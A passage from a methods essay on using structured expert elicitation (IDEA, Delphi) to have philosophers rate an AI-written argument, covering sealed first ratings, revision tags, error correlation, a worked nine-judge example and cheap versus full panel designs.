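Before inviting anyone, the organiser sends candidates a short questionnaire about their views on the asymmetry, where they trained and which AI tools they use. She then draws three names at random from those who accept the conclusion, three from those who reject it and three from the undecided. Bojke and colleagues warn that experts recommended by their peers may all be similar, and suggest filling a grid of backgrounds instead. If the field is too small to fill the grid, the organiser could include graduate students, whom Marcoci and colleagues suggest as reviewers in specialised fields.

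Jiang, Baribeau and colleagues (2026) wrote *A primer on expert elicitation with IDEA (Investigate Discuss Estimate Aggregate)* for researchers who run trials on rare diseases. They recommend paying the experts, rehearsing the session and then trying it out on one expert, and recording why people decline. On a philosophy panel, if several opponents of the conclusion decline because they don't want to read AI prose, the remaining opponents may be unusually open to it.

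Jiang and colleagues also mention that the US Food and Drug Administration recommends preregistering an elicitation. Before any judge answers, the organiser of a philosophy panel should publish the split, the scale, the formula for combining ratings and how revised ratings will be treated.

### The first ratings

Before reading the AI-written text, each judge writes down her view of its conclusion and a short analysis giving the strongest consideration on each side, and seals both. She then reads the text, rates it, and seals the rating.

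Judges need a shared scale. Here 0 means the text gives its conclusion no support, 0.5 means the argument faces a serious objection it can't fully meet, and 1 means no serious objection remains. For each part, the judge gives the lowest and highest ratings she finds realistic, then her best rating, then her reasons. The range shows which ratings she is willing to defend. Hemming and colleagues use words such as "realistic" to discourage people from giving a range that covers the whole scale.

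The argument needs both premises and the inference, so its overall rating shouldn't be higher than the rating of its weakest part. If a judge rates the second premise 0.3 and the whole argument 0.7, the facilitator should ask whether she made a mistake, without suggesting which number to change.

Rules for the reasons judges give also help. Cooper and colleagues' scoring rules give a critique no strength for appealing to authority, for example by noting that most philosophers reject a view, and little for calling a plausible claim unjustified without explaining what is wrong with it. If the panel's judges follow the same rules, their colleagues will have reasons they can check.

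IDEA lets experts consult anyone except each other before the first round. That works well when each expert can find different data, but two philosophers may well ask the same colleague. The judges should therefore list the people, texts and AI tools they consulted.

Jiang and colleagues send experts background material before the session to save time, while Hemming and colleagues recommend withholding it until after the first round, so that experts start from their own reasoning and sources. The second approach suits this panel better, because if the judges had already read a text against the second premise, the organiser could not tell which of them would have found that text's objection on their own.

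### Feedback, discussion and second ratings

The facilitator then circulates every rating and reason under code names, along with the best available text arguing for the opposite view. The judges discuss their reasons on a video call. Jiang and colleagues saw high engagement in such calls and found that 15 minutes was generally enough to discuss two quantities.

Afterwards each judge rates everything again in private. If she changes a rating, she writes down why and gives the change one of three tags:

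- New argument: she accepts a consideration that she had not thought of or had underrated, and states it.
- Corrected misreading: she had misunderstood the text, and cites the sentence.
- Deference: she moved because others disagreed, or because they know more about the subject.

Cooper and colleagues similarly have a rater who has overlooked a point add a new rating and note the cause of the revision in a comment, and they keep the original rating in the dataset. They don't report how often each cause occurred, and nobody seems to have tested whether tags separate good revisions from bad ones.

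For each step, the table lists the kind of independence it protects and an estimate of the time it takes. Cooper and colleagues' raters took about 5 to 15 minutes per rating for short texts, which is the best guide to how long the sealed ratings will take.

| Step | Independence it protects | Minutes per judge | Evidence on accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split the position | None; a bad split adds a shared error | 0 | Little |
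| Recruit from different schools | Source independence | 15 | Factual questions and simulations |
| Seal a prior view and a short analysis | Source independence, by recording a view formed without the text | 45 | Factual questions only |
| Read the text | None; every judge shares it | 15 | Not applicable |
| Seal ratings, ranges and reasons | Separation | 45 | Factual questions only |
| Read anonymous feedback | Error independence, in part, by hiding who holds which view | 20 | Factual questions only |
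| Discuss reasons | None; it may make errors smaller or more alike | 45 | Factual questions only |
| Rate again in private, with tags | Error independence, in part, by letting judges dissent unseen | 25 | Factual questions only; none for tags |
| Publish both rounds and the dissents | None; it preserves the separate first ratings for readers | 10 | Not applicable |

This comes to three hours and 40 minutes per judge, or 33 hours for nine. The calendar time is longer, with Hemming and colleagues allowing two weeks to four months for preparation and two to six weeks for the elicitation. They also advise asking no more than 15 to 20 questions in a day of face-to-face work. At five ratings per text, a panel could assess at most three or four texts a day, even if the judges had written their analyses beforehand.

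### Nine judges before and after discussion

Suppose the judges rate the argument's overall strength as follows.

| Judge | First rating | Second rating | Tag |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 0.4 | New argument |
| B | 0.3 | 0.5 | New argument |
| C | 0.3 | 0.5 | Corrected misreading |
| D | 0.4 | 0.6 | Deference |
| E | 0.5 | 0.6 | Deference |
| F | 0.6 | 0.6 | No change |
| G | 0.7 | 0.7 | No change |
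| H | 0.7 | 0.7 | No change |
| I | 0.8 | 0.8 | No change |
| Average | 0.50 | 0.60 | |
| Spread (standard deviation) | 0.20 | 0.12 | |

The panel now looks more favourable and more united, but the five judges who moved had all just read the same feedback and heard the same discussion. Treating the nine second ratings as separate measurements would therefore overstate the precision of the average. The variance has fallen from 0.040 to 0.013, about a third of its earlier value, which would suggest an average as precise as one from 27 separate judges with the first round's spread.

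With s² for each judge's error variance and r for the error correlation, as before, the expected variance of the ratings around the panel's own average is

s²(1 − r).

The spread can therefore shrink because the errors became smaller or because they became more alike. Dividing the summed squares by eight instead of nine, because the deviations are measured from the panel's own average, gives variances of 0.045 in the first round and 0.015 in the second. If the correlation was 0.3 before the discussion, s² was 0.045/0.7, or about 0.064. The table shows two accounts of what happened next that both fit the second ratings exactly.

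| | Each judge's error variance | Error correlation | Typical error of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before discussion | 0.064 | 0.30 | 0.16 |
| After, if errors became smaller | 0.021 | 0.30 | 0.09 |
| After, if errors only became more alike | 0.064 | 0.77 | 0.23 |

The discussion made the average much more accurate in one case and less accurate in the other. The ratings can't show which happened, and the starting correlation of 0.3 is a guess.

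The problem is familiar in medicine, where Soares and colleagues point out that consensus methods can reduce the variation between experts, which may make the combined range artificially narrow.

### How the tags change the reading

The tags give the organiser some evidence about why the spread shrank. A and B had argued that it isn't arbitrary to treat suffering and happiness differently, because a miserable child could complain of having been created, while a happy child whom nobody creates never exists to complain. H replied that this proves too much. Suppose a couple can have either a child with a barely good life or a different child with an excellent life. If they choose the first, that child has no complaint and the other never exists, yet many people think the couple have made the worse choice. A and B accepted that this weakened their objection, and they raised their ratings.

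Their revisions are evidence that the reply survives scrutiny by two people who were inclined to reject it, although only H found it.

C had read the text as saying that couples have a duty to have happy children, but its position is only that they have a reason to, which other reasons may outweigh. Because she had first rated a different argument, her second rating should replace the first in the panel's average, though the first stays on the record.

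D and E wrote that the specialists on the panel had rated the argument higher. The average already includes the specialists' ratings, so D's and E's revisions count those opinions again, though D and E may be right to trust the specialists. If the organiser restores D's and E's first ratings, the average becomes 0.57 and the spread 0.13.

This small correction changes the main result. In the second round, six of the nine judges rated the argument above 0.5. Without the two changes made in deference, only four did, the same number as before the discussion. An organiser who reported that two-thirds of the panel found the argument fairly strong would be counting two judges who had given no reason of their own.

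The best summary of these numbers depends on the tags. If all five changes had been deference, it would be the original average of 0.50. If all five judges had corrected a misreading, it would be 0.60.

Judges tag their own reasons, and they may not recognise or admit deference. The organiser can ask them to write each reason before choosing a tag, then have someone outside the panel tag the same reasons without seeing the ratings. If a judge writes only that she found H's reply convincing, and can't say in her own words what is wrong with the idea about complaints, the outside reader should count the change as deference.

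The judges who didn't change their ratings (F, G, H and I) should also give reasons, by answering the strongest remaining objection in writing. Every rating that changed in this example went up, perhaps because the high raters had the better arguments, or perhaps because they were more confident. The written answers would help to show which.

### Choosing between the main options

Equal weights are the better default because no test of the judges closely matches their task. The choice of weights can affect the result more than the discussion does. For example, the organiser might give all the weight to the two judges who found the most planted errors in a test. The first-round result would then be 0.35 if those judges were B and D, but 0.75 if they were G and I.

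The choice between holding a discussion and only sending feedback is less clear. Bojke and colleagues had participants learn about an invented medical problem from simulated data, then showed them group summaries that differed from the participants' own estimates by varying amounts. They found no evidence that people who revised their answers differed in accuracy from those who didn't. They therefore doubted the value of repeated Delphi rounds and recommended asking experts individually. But summaries of estimates give participants no objections to check. Discussion is worth its 45 minutes mainly when the judges have given conflicting reasons. If their reasons are similar, written feedback is enough.

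A panel should rate both the argument and the conclusion, and report the ratings separately. The two are easy to confuse in this example, because anyone who accepts the first premise must accept or reject the second along with the conclusion. Asking judges whether the second premise is true would therefore amount to asking about the conclusion again, so they rate how well the text supports that premise instead.

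Adding judges helps a panel find flaws more than it improves the average judgment. Hemming and colleagues recommend 10 to 20 participants, but cite evidence that groups improve only slightly beyond six to 12. The table shows the effective number of judges at two error correlations, and the chance that at least one judge notices a subtle flaw if each independently has a 20% chance of noticing it.

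| Judges | Effective number if r = 0.3 | Effective number if r = 0.1 | Chance that someone notices the flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.3 | 3.6 | 67% |
| 9 | 2.6 | 5.0 | 87% |
| 20 | 3.0 | 6.9 | 99% |

Going from five judges to nine makes the average only slightly more accurate if the judges' errors have a correlation of 0.3, but it makes someone much more likely to find the flaw. The last column overstates this chance, because judges with similar training tend to miss the same things. Finding the flaw helps only if the other judges hear about it and check it.

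The organiser also has to decide whether the AI system may reply to objections. Marcoci and colleagues expect that IDEA would need extra rounds in peer review so that reviewers could consider authors' responses. A philosophy panel could allow replies too, but a revised text is a new position. Judges who have discussed the old position can no longer give separate first ratings of the new one, so the organiser would need new judges to get those ratings.

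### A cheap version and a full one

Soares and colleagues think structured elicitation suits decisions important enough to justify the resources it takes. Most AI-written arguments won't meet that standard. *The principles and methods behind EFSA's Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis* describes a lighter, "semi-formal" procedure for food safety. Its minimum requirements include a question fixed in advance, a clearly defined group of suitable experts, basic training, time to review the evidence, and a method that limits bias, for example by collecting individual judgments before any group judgment.

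A cheap philosophy panel can satisfy all of these without a meeting. It resembles the Medical Research Council protocol, which Soares and colleagues suggest for decisions under time pressure. In that protocol, experts normally answer alone and get equal weight.

| | Cheap version | Full version |
|---|---|---|
| Judges | Five | Nine |
| Before reading | Sealed view of the conclusion | Sealed view and a short analysis |
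| Ratings | One sealed round, with reasons | Two rounds, with ranges, reasons and tags |
| Contact between judges | None | Anonymous feedback, then discussion |
| What the organiser publishes | All ratings and objections | Both rounds, tags, objections and dissents |
| Time per judge | About 1 hour | About 3 hours 40 minutes |
| Total time | About 5 hours | About 33 hours |

The simpler version keeps separation, and it can keep much of the source independence if the organiser recruits with the same care, but it mostly loses the checking of objections. If one of the five judges finds a serious flaw, the other four never hear of it, and her low rating lowers the average only a little. For about ten more minutes per judge, the organiser can send everyone a list of the objections and ask which ones succeed. The organiser should keep these answers apart from the sealed ratings.

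An organiser could run six cheap panels for the cost of one full panel. If she wants to know how good an AI system's arguments usually are, she will learn more by having six texts judged than one. If a decision depends on a single argument, she could start with a cheap panel and run the full one only if the judges disagree about whether an objection succeeds. The full panel would need new judges, since the first five have already read the text.

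### Wording the result

A report on the nine judges might put the result like this:

> Nine philosophers with differing prior views rated the strength of this AI-written argument at 0.50 on average before discussion (range 0.2 to 0.8) and 0.60 after it. Without changes made only in deference to others, the average after discussion was 0.57. These ratings measure the strength of the argument, not the probability that its conclusion is true.

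The sentence gives the first average before the second because only the first ratings were separate. It gives the range because an average of 0.50 could also come from nine judges who all thought the argument middling. The last clause is there to keep readers from taking 0.60 to mean a 60% chance that the conclusion is true. The organiser shouldn't add that experts "validated" the argument, or that the judges "converged", which suggests that they converged on something. She should also avoid a third decimal place, since Marcoci and colleagues warn that numerical scores can give an unwarranted impression of precision.

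The dissents should appear next to that sentence, in the dissenters' own words. A still rates the argument at 0.4, and a reader deciding whether to rely on the argument needs to know that A thinks H's reply weakens the objection about complaints without defeating it. Hemming and colleagues ask experts to review the final results and sign off on them. On a philosophy panel, the form should make clear that the judges are confirming only that the record is accurate, so that nobody can later present their nine signatures as endorsements.
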